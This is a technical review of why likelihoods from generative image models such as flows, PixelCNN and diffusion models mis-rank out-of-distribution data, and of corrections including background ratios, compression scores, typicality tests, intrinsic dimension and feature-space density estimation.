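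Kamkari and colleagues argue that outliers with a low intrinsic dimension can have a high density but almost no probability. They illustrate this with a model of three-dimensional data that mixes two Gaussians far apart. The familiar one is shaped like a pancake, wide in two directions and thin in the third. The other is shaped like a needle, wide in one direction and thin in two. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 in the wide directions and $10^{-8}$ in the thin ones, and the needle contains a millionth of the probability. The density at the needle's centre is then about 100 times that at the pancake's centre. Samples from this model would almost never come from the needle, but a likelihood score would rank it as the more familiar of the two.

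This explanation accounts for the direction of the failure. To give a high density to outliers with more dimensions than the familiar data, the model would have to assign them a lot of probability, and it would then generate them. If the outliers have fewer dimensions, the model can give them a high density while assigning them almost no probability.

Kamkari and colleagues used the flow to estimate the intrinsic dimension at each image, by counting the directions in which a small change to the latent vector noticeably changes the image. For a flow trained on FashionMNIST, the MNIST digits had higher likelihoods than the clothing but lower dimensions, as predicted. For a flow trained on MNIST, likelihood alone separated the two. A detector that uses both likelihood and dimension did much better than likelihood alone on the dataset pairs where likelihood fails. This supports the explanation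 but doesn't show why the model places high density on house numbers.

### The choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, question whether density should be used to identify outliers at all. An invertible change of coordinates, such as rescaling brightness values, changes an input's density. But it keeps all the information about the input, so it should not change whether the input is an outlier.

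In the Gaussian example, we could describe each point by its distance from the origin and a set of angles instead of 3,072 ordinary coordinates. This changes neither the points nor their probabilities, but the density now includes a factor of $r^{3071}$, where $r$ is the distance, so it peaks near the shell that contains most of the samples. Outliers from $N(0, 0.5I)$ then have a log-density about 296 nats lower than the model's own samples, instead of 768 nats higher.

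Le Lan and Dinh prove that for almost any data distribution with a positive density everywhere, some invertible change of coordinates makes the density uniform. Every input then has the same likelihood and passes a typicality test. Another change of coordinates can make the density follow any chosen score that is continuous and stays above some positive minimum. A third can swap the densities of one familiar input and one outlier without changing the overall distribution.

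One of their examples uses pixel colours. Nearly all the pixels in a picture are shades of black, spread over a cube of colour space with sides of 10 units. About one in a thousand is white, within a cube with sides of one unit. One in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, within a cube the same size as the white one. The black pixels are a thousand times as common as the white ones but are spread over a thousand times the volume, so black and white have equal densities. Both a likelihood score and a typicality test therefore flag only the dark grey pixels, although a person looking at the picture would notice the white ones.

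This argument shows that even a perfect density model does not guarantee reliable novelty detection without an assumption about the coordinates. It does not imply that SVHN in particular will receive higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10. The proofs also assume continuous inputs, whereas digital images are discrete. Le Lan and Dinh reply that a similar problem arises with discrete inputs, because someone has to decide which inputs count as distinct.

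### Local pixel patterns

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, trace the failure to what flows learn. They first observe that the training objective evaluates the density only at the training images. For any bounded density, there is another with the same values at all the training images, and so the same training likelihood, but arbitrarily high values at any finite set of other images. The model's architecture and how it is trained determine which of the two it ends up close to.

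In a coupling layer, a larger $s$ increases the likelihood through the volume term. But $e^s$ also multiplies $x_{\mathrm{change}} + t$, and large latent values have a low density under the Gaussian. A large $s$ therefore gives a high likelihood only if $-t$ accurately predicts $x_{\mathrm{change}}$, so flows give a high likelihood to images whose pixels are easy to predict from other pixels.

RealNVP commonly divides the pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so each pixel that the layer changes is surrounded by pixels that the layer can use. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in clothing, digits and photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues displayed the predictions of a small RealNVP model trained on FashionMNIST and found that they were also accurate for MNIST digits. The values of $s$ were especially large in plain backgrounds and patches of a single colour, which are common in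 simple images.

Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced the checkerboard with a division into top and bottom halves, so that neighbouring pixels were of little use for prediction. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, as expected. The second predicted the top half of a digit almost perfectly, although the flow had been trained only on clothing and one half of a digit does not determine the other. This was possible because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in its changes to the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. They call this coupling layer co-adaptation. It also works for unfamiliar images, because copying information does not depend on what an image shows.

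If these two shortcuts cause the failure, blocking them should reduce it. One test divided the image so that information about a part had to pass through three layers before it could help to predict that part. FashionMNIST then had a higher average likelihood than MNIST. Another test inserted a narrow layer of 100, 50 or 10 units into the networks that compute $s$ and $t$. This lowered the likelihood of MNIST below that of FashionMNIST without reducing the likelihood of FashionMNIST. Both changes also helped on CelebA, but SVHN images still had a slightly higher likelihood than CelebA images.

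These experiments are good evidence about the flows tested. A conference reviewer of *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* considered some of the conclusions too general, and the paper's later abstract specifies that it focuses on flows based on coupling layers. Co-adaptation cannot explain failures in PixelCNN or VAEs, which have no coupling layers. The general point about predictable pixels may still apply, since PixelCNN also predicts each pixel from others, and pixels on plain surfaces should be easy to predict.

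### Is the model at fault?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set explanation. They argue that we would not expect a house number to appear among CIFAR-10 images, even in an infinitely large sample. If so, the true density of house numbers is zero, and a perfect model would detect all of them by likelihood alone. The high likelihood that a trained model assigns to them must then be an error in the model.

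A model can rate outliers as more likely than familiar data even when its error is extremely small by the usual standards. Suppose there are a million possible familiar images, all equally likely, and 10,000 possible outliers. A model that moves 1% of its probability from the familiar images to the outliers gives each outlier a probability of 0.000001 and each familiar image slightly less. It still generates familiar images 99% of the time, and its average log-likelihood is only 0.01 nats below that of a perfect model. With 100 possible outliers, moving 0.01% of the probability has the same effect. Zhang and colleagues think real datasets may behave similarly, because there are many more ways to arrange pixels into a textured pattern than into a smooth one.

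They also object that the typical-set explanation requires the outliers to lie where the familiar distribution has positive density. In that case, no detector could be perfect, and a wrong model might do better than the right one. They confirmed the second point by treating a large pretrained Glow as the true distribution and training a smaller one on 40,000 of its samples. With CelebA as the outliers, the true model had an AUROC of 96% and the smaller model, when partly trained, had 98%, even though it fit the samples less well (3.67 bits per dimension, compared with 3.45 for the true model).

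This objection is weaker than it sounds. The two distributions in the Gaussian example overlap everywhere, so some error is unavoidable, but it is negligible because a threshold at a squared norm of 2,048 is 13 standard deviations from the average squared norm of each. It is also no contradiction that a wrong model can be a better detector, because the best score depends on the outliers as well as on the familiar data.

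Zhang and colleagues raise another objection that is harder to answer. The typical set is not the only small set with nearly all the probability. In the coin example, we could replace one sequence with 75 heads in the set with the all-heads sequence. The new set would be the same size and slightly more probable, so size and probability alone give no reason to treat all heads as an outlier. They see typicality tests as a useful correction for a known error. If a model tends to give unfamiliar images too high a likelihood, flagging unusually high likelihoods will catch them.

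Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is impossible to test whether the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN are separate. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that they are, because even the slightest Gaussian noise in the images would make the density positive everywhere. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that if the supports are separate, a perfect model would have an infinite divergence for the outliers and likelihood would work. They conclude that poor fit may be part of the problem. However, a flow with a Gaussian latent distribution gives every possible image a positive density, so on Zhang and colleagues' view it is always at least slightly wrong, because it can never exactly reproduce a support that excludes some images.

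### Experiments that separate the explanations

Several of the best-known results cannot settle the dispute because they fit too many of the explanations. Explanations based on variance, entropy, intrinsic dimension and predictable pixels all imply that simple images will receive higher likelihoods than complex ones, that constant images will receive the highest, and that swapping the two datasets will remove the failure. Typicality and misestimation are also compatible with these results. The most informative experiments change the model while keeping the data fixed, or make a poor fit impossible.

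Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST. Ordinary training gave an average test log-likelihood of −1,550 and an AUROC of 9.7% against MNIST. When they also penalised high likelihoods for MNIST images, the log-likelihood was −1,562 and the AUROC was 100%. The datasets had the same variance, entropy, intrinsic dimension and coordinates in both cases, so none of these properties makes the failure inevitable, even for a model that fits the familiar data well. Kirichenko and colleagues obtained a similar result with flows, and they also improved the ranking without training on outliers by using narrow layers.

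These results support the view that many models fit the training data about equally well, and that ordinary training tends to find one that also assigns high likelihood to simple images. They are consistent with the entropy formula, because the penalty increases the divergence of MNIST from the model. They also limit the variance argument, which holds for all weights only for constant-volume flows and under a rough approximation. If the cause is misestimation, the error must be systematic, since five separately trained Glow models all showed it.

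High dimension alone is not enough to cause this either. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow on 1,792 features from an ImageNet classifier instead of 3,072 pixel values, CIFAR-10 had a higher average likelihood than SVHN, with an AUROC of 73%.

A model cannot fit its own samples poorly, because it is by definition the distribution they come from. Yet Kamkari and colleagues found that these samples almost always had lower likelihoods than images from unfamiliar datasets, even for models trained on MNIST, which had seemed to work properly. They conclude that poor fit cannot be the whole explanation. But a flow's samples come from a distribution with positive density everywhere, so the result does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' claim about real datasets with separate supports.

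The two groups' results also conflict. Zhang and colleagues' AUROC of 96% means that their Glow's samples usually had higher likelihoods than CelebA portraits. Kamkari and colleagues list nearly the same comparison, of CelebA with samples from a flow trained on CIFAR-10, among their failures. They used a different flow and a cropped version of CelebA, so the effect may depend on such details.

On real data, the two groups disagree less than they seem to. Both assume that images of house numbers lie outside the distribution of CIFAR-10 and think the model goes wrong in a region with very little probability. Zhang and colleagues call this misestimation, while Kamkari and colleagues regard the model as a good fit overall and use intrinsic dimension to explain how it can be wrong there. Either way, comparing likelihoods on familiar test data is a poor way to choose a density model for detection,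 since it would have selected the PixelCNN++ version with an AUROC of 9.7% over the other version.

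## Correcting likelihood, or estimating density on features

Researchers have tried to make likelihood work for novelty detection in two ways. Some keep a generative model of pixels but change how the detector uses it. Others fit the density model to the features of an encoder, which is any trained network that turns an image into a feature vector.

### Dividing by a background model

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) attributed the failures of likelihood scores to the parts of an input that reveal little about its class. In FashionMNIST, these are the black pixels around each garment. The log-likelihood of PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels in an image, so the mostly black MNIST digits tend to score high. GC-content, the share of letters that are G or C, causes a similar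 problem in DNA, and it ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria.

Their remedy uses two models of the same design. The first learns from the ordinary training data. For the second, called the background model, the builder damages the training data by replacing each pixel value or letter, with probability $\mu$, by a random different one. Values of $\mu$ between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked well. The damage breaks up shapes and genetic patterns, so the second model should learn only general statistics. The score is

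$$s(x) = \log p(x) - \log p_0(x)$$

where $p$ is the first model and $p_0$ the background model. If both models rate the background of an input equally well, it cancels, and only the parts specific to the familiar classes affect the score.

This score would be the best possible if outliers followed the background model, so it involves the assumption that they look like damaged training data. Its average over any distribution $q$ is

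$$\mathbb{E}_q[s(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The entropy of $q$ no longer appears, so simple images lose their automatic advantage. But the score still depends on how badly each model fits the outliers, which neither model's training controls.

With FashionMNIST as the familiar data and MNIST as the unfamiliar, the ratio raised AUROC from 8.9% to 99.4%. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar, AUROC rose from 9.5% to 93.1%. On the genomics task, where the outliers are newly discovered bacteria, it rose from 62.6% to 75.5%. An ensemble of 20 classifiers reached 69.5% on this task, and the Mahalanobis distance reached 52.5%. The relative Mahalanobis distance, tested later, also scored lower than the ratio.

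These results depend on tuning. To choose $\mu$ and a penalty on large weights, Ren and colleagues used a third dataset as sample outliers, such as greyscale CIFAR-10 images for the SVHN test. They suggest simulating outliers when no real ones are available.

### Subtracting the compressed file size

*Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) uses an ordinary lossless image compressor as a background model that needs no training.

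They started from the observation that likelihood falls as images become more complex. In one experiment, they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels until each image was a single colour, and the likelihood rose at every step. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed file size was −0.90 or stronger across twelve datasets. File size alone detected SVHN about as poorly as Glow's likelihood did, with an AUROC of 7.7% against 8.3%.

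Let $b(x)$ be the number of bits per dimension that the generative model needs for an image, and $L(x)$ the size of the losslessly compressed file divided by the number of pixel values. With the sign turned so that higher means more familiar, the score is

$$s(x) = L(x) - b(x)$$

This is also a likelihood ratio, because a compressor that stores an image in $n$ bits corresponds to a model that gives the image a probability of $2^{-n}$. Images that compress to smaller files therefore have higher probability under that model.

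Suppose a compressor reduces a 32 by 32 pixel image of a house number, with three colour channels, from 3,072 bytes to 960 bytes, or 7,680 bits. Dividing by the 3,072 pixel values gives $L(x) = 2.50$. A PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 encodes the image at 1.19 bits per dimension, and subtracting this from $L(x)$ gives a score of 1.31. The table compares this image with three others. The model's figures are the averages that Serrà and colleagues measured for each kind of image, and the file sizes are invented.

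| Image | Model, bits per dimension | Compressed file | File, bits per dimension | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 2.21 | 1,536 bytes | 4.00 | 1.79 |
| House number | 1.19 | 960 bytes | 2.50 | 1.31 |
| Single colour | 0.25 | 12 bytes | 0.03 | −0.22 |
| Random noise | 8.22 | 3,072 bytes | 8.00 | −0.22 |

Likelihood alone ranks the single colour as most familiar and places the house number above the photograph. The corrected score ranks the photograph first. Serrà and colleagues mention zero as a natural threshold, because below it the general-purpose compressor predicts the image better than the trained model does. In this example, that threshold would reject the single colour and the noise but accept the house number.

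With Glow and a modern compressor, FLIF, the correction raised AUROC from 8.3% to 95.0% on SVHN, from 62.1% to 86.3% on CelebA and from 58.2% to 73.6% on CIFAR-100. Some of the apparent detection of CIFAR-100 comes from Glow overfitting its training images, which were also the familiar images in this test. CIFAR-10's own test images, scored as if they were outliers, had an AUROC of 61.8% instead of 50%. PixelCNN++ showed little of this effect (51.4%), and with it the corrected score reached only 53.5% on CIFAR-100.

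Performance also depends on the compressor. For a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC on MNIST was 99.7% with FLIF, 84.1% with PNG and 49.3% with JPEG2000. A builder can run several compressors and keep the smallest file for each image, but can't tell from familiar data alone whether the result is good enough.

### Testing for typicality in batches

The typicality test, which flags unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones, needs neither a background model nor a compressor. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, apply it to a batch of $M$ inputs in four steps:

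1. Estimate the model's entropy $\hat H$ by averaging $-\log p(x)$ over the training data.
2. Compute how far the batch average lies from that value:

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat H\right|$$

3. Draw many random batches of the same size from held-out familiar data, compute $\hat\epsilon$ for each, and take the 99th percentile as the threshold.
4. Flag the whole batch if its $\hat\epsilon$ exceeds the threshold.

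The test can work only if the average likelihood of unfamiliar data differs from that of familiar data. Larger batches make a given difference easier to detect, because the random variation of the average shrinks as $1/\sqrt{M}$ for a batch of $M$ examples. Suppose log-likelihoods are normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of data, and the outliers' average is 1.5 standard deviations higher than that of the familiar data. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test detects 14% of single outliers, 32% of pairs and 98% of batches of ten.

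The results for Glow follow this pattern. The table gives the share of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged, with false alarms on at most 2% of familiar batches.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

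Batching helps only if every input in the batch comes from the same source. One outlier among nine familiar images shifts the average a tenth as much as ten outliers would. The test therefore suits a builder who wants to know whether a camera has changed, but it is little help in finding one strange picture in an ordinary stream.

No practical batch size helps when the likelihoods of the two datasets are nearly the same. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. A Glow model trained on CelebA gave CIFAR images an average likelihood closer to the training average than that of CelebA's test images. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST gave almost the same likelihoods to FashionMNIST and NotMNIST, a set of letters in various typefaces, and the test flagged about 1% of NotMNIST batches at every batch size.

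Serrà and colleagues tried a two-sided test on single images, scoring each by the distance between its log-likelihood and the average. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC on SVHN from 8.3% to 84.5% but lowered it on CelebA from 62.1% to 45.8%. Treating high likelihood as a sign of novelty makes detection worse wherever low likelihood was already the right signal.

Nalisnick and colleagues also tested a version that uses only a flow's latent vector. It flags images whose latent vectors fall too far from the thin shell where a Gaussian's samples lie. With a flow trained on FashionMNIST, it flagged 96% of pairs of NotMNIST letters but no MNIST batches, even with 25 digits in each. The full likelihood also includes the volume term, and the digits may differ from the training images in that term.

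### Two thresholds: likelihood and intrinsic dimension

If high likelihood is misleading only in regions that hold little of the model's total probability, a detector can check for such regions directly. Kamkari and colleagues accept an input only if both its log-likelihood and its estimated local intrinsic dimension are high enough. A high likelihood with a low dimension suggests that the input lies on a spike in the density that contains almost no probability.

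For a flow, they estimate the dimension as the number of singular values above a small cut-off $\tau$ in the matrix of derivatives of the generated image with respect to the latent vector. No single $\tau$ worked for every dataset, so they choose it to make the counts on training images match those from a simpler method based on nearest neighbours, which requires no outliers.

They compared their method with the two ratio corrections on the same flow. The table gives the AUROC results. Likelihood alone already works in the last three rows.

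| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Compression | Background ratio | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 7.3% | 93.9% | 66.6% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.3% | 83.5% | 29.9% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 39.1% | 47.9% | 39.6% | 65.5% |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 100.0% | 94.5% | 94.4% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 77.1% | 30.2% | 98.7% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.6% | 63.9% | 9.9% | 99.6% |

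The last three rows show that both ratio corrections can ruin a detector that was working. Earlier studies mostly missed this problem because they tested the corrections on the pairs where likelihood fails. The background ratio also did far worse on SVHN than the 93.1% that Ren and colleagues measured with PixelCNN++, so its success does not automatically carry over to another model.

The column for two thresholds overstates how well the method would work in practice. One threshold traces a single curve of detections against false alarms, but two thresholds can produce many different detection rates for the same rate of false alarms. Kamkari and colleagues take the best of these at each point, and someone building a detector without outliers could not know which pair of thresholds that is. This measure also cannot fall below the AUROC of likelihood alone, because the dimension threshold can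 be set so low that every input passes. The perfect record in the last three rows is therefore guaranteed by construction. The improvement in the first three rows is evidence that dimension is useful, though a detector with thresholds set in advance would do somewhat worse.

### Adding noise to raise the entropy

Outliers can get high likelihoods because their entropy is low, and adding random noise raises entropy. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, first showed that noise added only to SVHN images brings the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 flow close to 100%. A real detector does not know which images are unfamiliar, so their method, SPEM, estimates it from features:

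1. Pass the training images through a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet and store their features.
2. For a new image, find $\lambda$, its highest cosine similarity to any stored feature vector.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $(1-\lambda)\alpha$ to every pixel value.
4. Use the flow's log-likelihood of the noisy image as the score.

Kim and Yoon set $\alpha = 0.4$, so on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an image with a similarity of 0.9 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, and one with a similarity of 0.6 gets 0.16. They also prove a lower bound on the gap in average log-likelihood between familiar and unfamiliar data. The bound rises as the noise on outliers increases relative to the noise on familiar images.

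SPEM raised the AUROC from 2.6% to 99.2% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 63.5% to 98.3% for CIFAR-10 against CelebA. Unlike the ratio corrections, it also did well where likelihood already worked. On the same flow, the background ratio lowered the AUROC for MNIST against FashionMNIST from 97.9% to 8.7%, and the compression score lowered it to 34.1%, while SPEM raised it to 100%.

Almost none of this success requires the flow. Using $\lambda$ alone as the score matched or beat SPEM on nine of ten dataset pairs and was 0.03 points behind on the tenth. Kim and Yoon also tried giving the flow only the noise, without the image. This worked about as well as SPEM, although the amount of noise was the only information left about the image.

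They respond with a test in which $\lambda$ is only moderately informative. With SVHN as the familiar data, they drew similarities at random so that $\lambda$ alone had an AUROC of 75.9% against CIFAR-10. SPEM then reached 81.6%, so the flow can contribute something. But the same flow's plain likelihood had an AUROC of 99.7% on this pair, so combining it with the random similarities made a nearly perfect score much worse.

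Ranking by $\lambda$ is equivalent to using a nearest-neighbour score with $k = 1$, because when all vectors have length one, the stored vector with the highest cosine similarity is also the closest. The most successful correction of pixel likelihood is therefore largely a feature-based detector, with a flow added.

### Density models on features

Scoring features by their density is not new. The Mahalanobis distance already does this, since it ranks inputs by the density of a Gaussian fitted to the nearest class. The KNN score is also close to a likelihood. If $r_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest of $N$ training vectors in $m$ dimensions, a standard density estimate is

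$$\hat p(h) \propto \frac{k}{N\,r_k^{\,m}}$$

which falls as $r_k$ grows. Järve and colleagues describe the energy score as another stand-in for density, but that is harder to defend, because ordinary classifier training leaves the energy free to follow any function of the input. For a builder who has accepted density on features as a score, the practical question is how flexible the density model should be. A Gaussian has a fixed shape, and a diffusion model can take almost any.

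Researchers can convert a diffusion model into a smooth flow that carries each feature vector $z_0$ along a path to a vector $z_1$ with a nearly Gaussian distribution. The log-density is then

$$\log p_0(z_0) = \log p_1(z_1) + \int_0^1 \nabla\cdot f(z_t, t)\,dt$$

where $f$ is the velocity along the path. Its divergence, $\nabla\cdot f$, measures how fast neighbouring points spread apart, so the integral plays the same role as the volume term of an ordinary flow.

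Järve and colleagues trained such a model, called a variational diffusion model, on the features of the ResNet-18 classifiers that the OpenOOD suite provides. They tried three scores. The first is the full log-density, and the second keeps only $\log p_1(z_1)$, the density at the end of the path. For the third, top-$K$ diffusion loss, they condition the model on each of the classifier's five most probable classes in turn, measure how well it predicts the noise in a very noisy copy of the features, and check whether one class stands out. This third score is not a likelihood. The table compares the three scores' AUROCs with those of existing scores and of a Gaussian that ignores correlations between features. Each cell gives near-OOD first and far-OOD second.

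| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 90.64% / 92.96% | 80.18% / 82.40% | 81.57% / 93.16% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80% / 92.20% | 80.15% / 82.92% | 82.57% / 88.06% |
| ViM | 88.68% / 93.48% | 74.98% / 81.70% | 78.68% / 91.26% |
| Full log-density | 87.29% / 91.74% | 76.23% / 79.38% | 52.24% / 63.83% |
| End of path only | 89.36% / 92.54% | 75.87% / 78.05% | 59.09% / 71.05% |
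| Top-$K$ diffusion loss | 87.67% / 90.39% | 79.54% / 76.76% | 80.93% / 85.72% |
| Simple Gaussian | 69.24% / 75.40% | 70.48% / 67.21% | 70.89% / 77.19% |

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion densities come close to the best existing scores. On ImageNet-200, a version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the full log-density performs near chance on near-OOD data, and the simple Gaussian beats it by more than 13 points. Järve and colleagues suspect that the model was too small or poorly tuned for 200 classes. They conclude that better density estimators generally detect better, but their other results only partly support this. A mixture of Gaussians, though more flexible than a single Gaussian, did worse in five of the six comparisons.

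Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) had more success on the full ImageNet in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. They trained a diffusion model on the features of several pretrained encoders, with and without conditioning on the class. At test time, the class-conditional version uses the classifier's predicted class. The table gives average AUROCs over OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O. The first three encoders are transformers and the last three convolutional networks.

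| Score | ViT | Swin | DeiT | ResNet-50d | BiT | RepVGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 94.90% | 87.77% | 72.80% | 71.08% | 78.48% | 76.38% |
| KNN | 92.51% | 92.16% | 85.53% | 89.70% | 85.16% | 87.80% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.02% | 92.16% | 85.03% | 88.33% | 86.62% | 86.07% |
| ViM | 96.23% | 94.11% | 85.25% | 89.22% | 90.91% | 87.81% |
| Diffusion, no classes | 95.18% | 91.58% | 82.93% | 83.22% | 81.72% | 82.01% |
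| Diffusion, with classes | 96.35% | 91.97% | 83.79% | 84.12% | 82.83% | 83.35% |

The diffusion model with classes is the best score on ViT, where it beats the Mahalanobis distance by a third of a point. The Mahalanobis distance is better on the other five encoders, by 0.2 to 4.2 points. Ding and colleagues suggest that the convolutional networks are harder because they have 2,048 or more features, compared with 768 for ViT.

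They also varied the diffusion model's size, learning rate and training time on features from DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels. Models that fitted the familiar features better also detected outliers better. This is encouraging because a builder can measure fit without outliers, and in pixel space a better fit had not reliably meant better detection. But the experiment compared diffusion models only with each other. A Gaussian surely fits real features worse than a good diffusion model does, yet it detected outliers better on most of these encoders.

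### Was the fault in likelihood or in pixel space?

Moving from pixels to features greatly improved results on the best-known failure of likelihood, detecting SVHN house numbers with a model trained on CIFAR-10. The pixel diffusion model of Kamkari and colleagues had an AUROC of 6.4%, while the feature density of Järve and colleagues reached 93.28%. Ding and colleagues trained one diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels and another on ResNet-18 features. The pixel model gave house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, and the feature model gave them a lower one. Likelihood can therefore be useful, and both groups that used features attribute the problem to pixel space.

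An encoder discards most of the information in an image, including much of the fine texture that made house numbers easy to predict. It also rearranges what remains so that images of the same class lie close together. These experiments don't show which change matters more.

Le Lan and Dinh's objection that density depends on the choice of coordinates applies to features as much as to pixels. Suppose a positive feature $h$ has density $e^{-h}$. An input with $h = 0.1$ has a density of 0.90, and one with $h = 2$ has a density of 0.14. If we record $u = \log h$ instead, the density becomes $h e^{-h}$, which is 0.09 for the first input and 0.27 for the second. The ranking reverses, even though we can recover $h$ exactly from $u$.

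A linear change to the features multiplies every density by the same constant, so it preserves the ideal ranking, whereas a nonlinear change can alter it. Standardising the features, as Järve and colleagues did before training, is a linear change.

The success of density estimation on features is easier to explain by its assumption that outliers are uniform in the chosen coordinates. That assumption fails badly in pixel space but is less wrong in feature space, where photographs of unfamiliar things could plausibly scatter over the gaps between classes. Järve and colleagues conjecture that some transformation always makes the assumption exactly right, but constructing it would require knowing the outliers.

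### Diffusion scores without a likelihood

Another response is to keep the diffusion model and drop the likelihood. Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, measure how uncertain a pixel-space diffusion model is when it removes noise. They add noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$ to an image $x$ to obtain $x_t$. Many clean images could have produced $x_t$, and the ideal denoiser $D$ returns their average. Their covariance follows from the denoiser's derivatives:

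$$\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid x_t] = \sigma_t^2\,\nabla D(x_t)$$

The method adds up the few largest eigenvalues of this matrix, which measure the uncertainty in the directions where it is greatest. It averages this sum over several random draws of noise, standardises it using the training images, and adds up the results over several noise levels. A high total indicates an unfamiliar image. To avoid computing the whole matrix, the method shifts the noisy image slightly in opposite directions and compares the two denoised results.

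Shoushtari and colleagues argue from theory that uncertainty must be higher for outliers, but their proof shows something weaker. It compares two denoisers on the outliers, one trained on familiar data and one ideal for the outliers. It does not compare one denoiser's uncertainty on outliers with its uncertainty on familiar images, and a denoiser can be equally uncertain on both. For example, if the familiar data follows $N(0,1)$, the ideal denoiser is $D(x_t) = x_t/(1+\sigma_t^2)$. The remaining variance is then $\sigma_t^2/(1+\sigma_t^2)$ for every input, however extreme, so EigenScore could not distinguish outliers from familiar inputs.

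The score does carry information on real images, which are far from Gaussian. Over twelve pairs made from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, its average AUROC was 86.9%, compared with 81.7% for the best competitor, which measures how well a diffusion model reconstructs an image. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the score reached 88.4% and the reconstruction method 61.8%. On SVHN, the reconstruction method did better, with 94.4% against 82.5%. The score's results were weakest when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data, with no pair above 70.0%.

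Shoushtari and colleagues used a validation set to choose the number of noise levels and the averaging method. With one fixed setting for all pairs, the average fell to 83.4%, and CIFAR-100 against CelebA fell from 70.0% to 44.8%. The overall lead over reconstruction shrank to less than two points.

### What a second model costs

All of these methods cost more than the energy score or the Mahalanobis distance, but the amounts differ greatly.

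Density models on features take the least compute to train because a feature vector is much smaller than an image and the network can be simple. Ding and colleagues trained theirs in about 12 minutes on one graphics card, and it scored 1,500 feature vectors per second. Järve and colleagues needed about 200 minutes for each CIFAR dataset and 1,130 minutes for ImageNet-200 on an older card. Their simple Gaussian took less than a minute on a laptop processor.

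Pixel models take more computation. Serrà and colleagues report that training took some hours for images of only 32 by 32 pixels. The background ratio doubles the training time, and tuning multiplies it again because each value of $\mu$ requires a new background model. The two-threshold method reuses one trained flow, but its dimension estimate uses a matrix with more than nine million entries for each CIFAR-sized image. EigenScore runs the denoiser 600 times in each round of its calculation with five noise levels, 20 draws of noise and three eigenvalues, and it needs several rounds per image. Reducing the draws from 20 to five lowered the average AUROC by only 0.2 points, but still requires 150 runs per round.

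The case for accepting these drawbacks is strongest where there is no classifier or no labels. Ding and colleagues tested this on tissue samples, treating healthy tissue as familiar and tumours as unfamiliar. Using features from Uni, an encoder trained without labels on pathology images, the diffusion density had an AUROC of 89.38%. KNN, which also needs no labels and doesn't require a second model, had 88.36%. Replacing Uni with DINO, an encoder trained on everyday photographs, lowered the AUROCs to 61.29% and 60.77%, so the choice of encoder mattered far more here than the choice between diffusion density and KNN.

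## What comparisons across many models show

Most of the results so far come from a handful of networks, so a score's success may be due as much to the network's training as to the score itself. Testing many scores on many networks under the same rules helps to separate these two effects.

### The OpenOOD benchmark

The first version of *OpenOOD* ran 35 methods only once each on nine benchmarks, including four for OOD detection. Some classes it supplied as training outliers also appeared among the test outliers. Zhang and colleagues say this overlap turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. Their version 1.5 keeps the classes of training, validation and test outliers apart, and repeats every training run three times except on full ImageNet.

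For full ImageNet, the suite uses 45,000 images from the official validation set as familiar test data and keeps 5,000 for tuning. The near-OOD group consists of NINCO and SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images in 980 classes from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that contains ImageNet. The far-OOD group consists of iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The suite tunes methods with adjustable settings for the best AUROC on validation data in which the outliers are 1,763 images held back from OpenImage-O. Methods such as ReAct therefore get some help from outliers, while energy and the Mahalanobis distance get none because they have nothing to tune.

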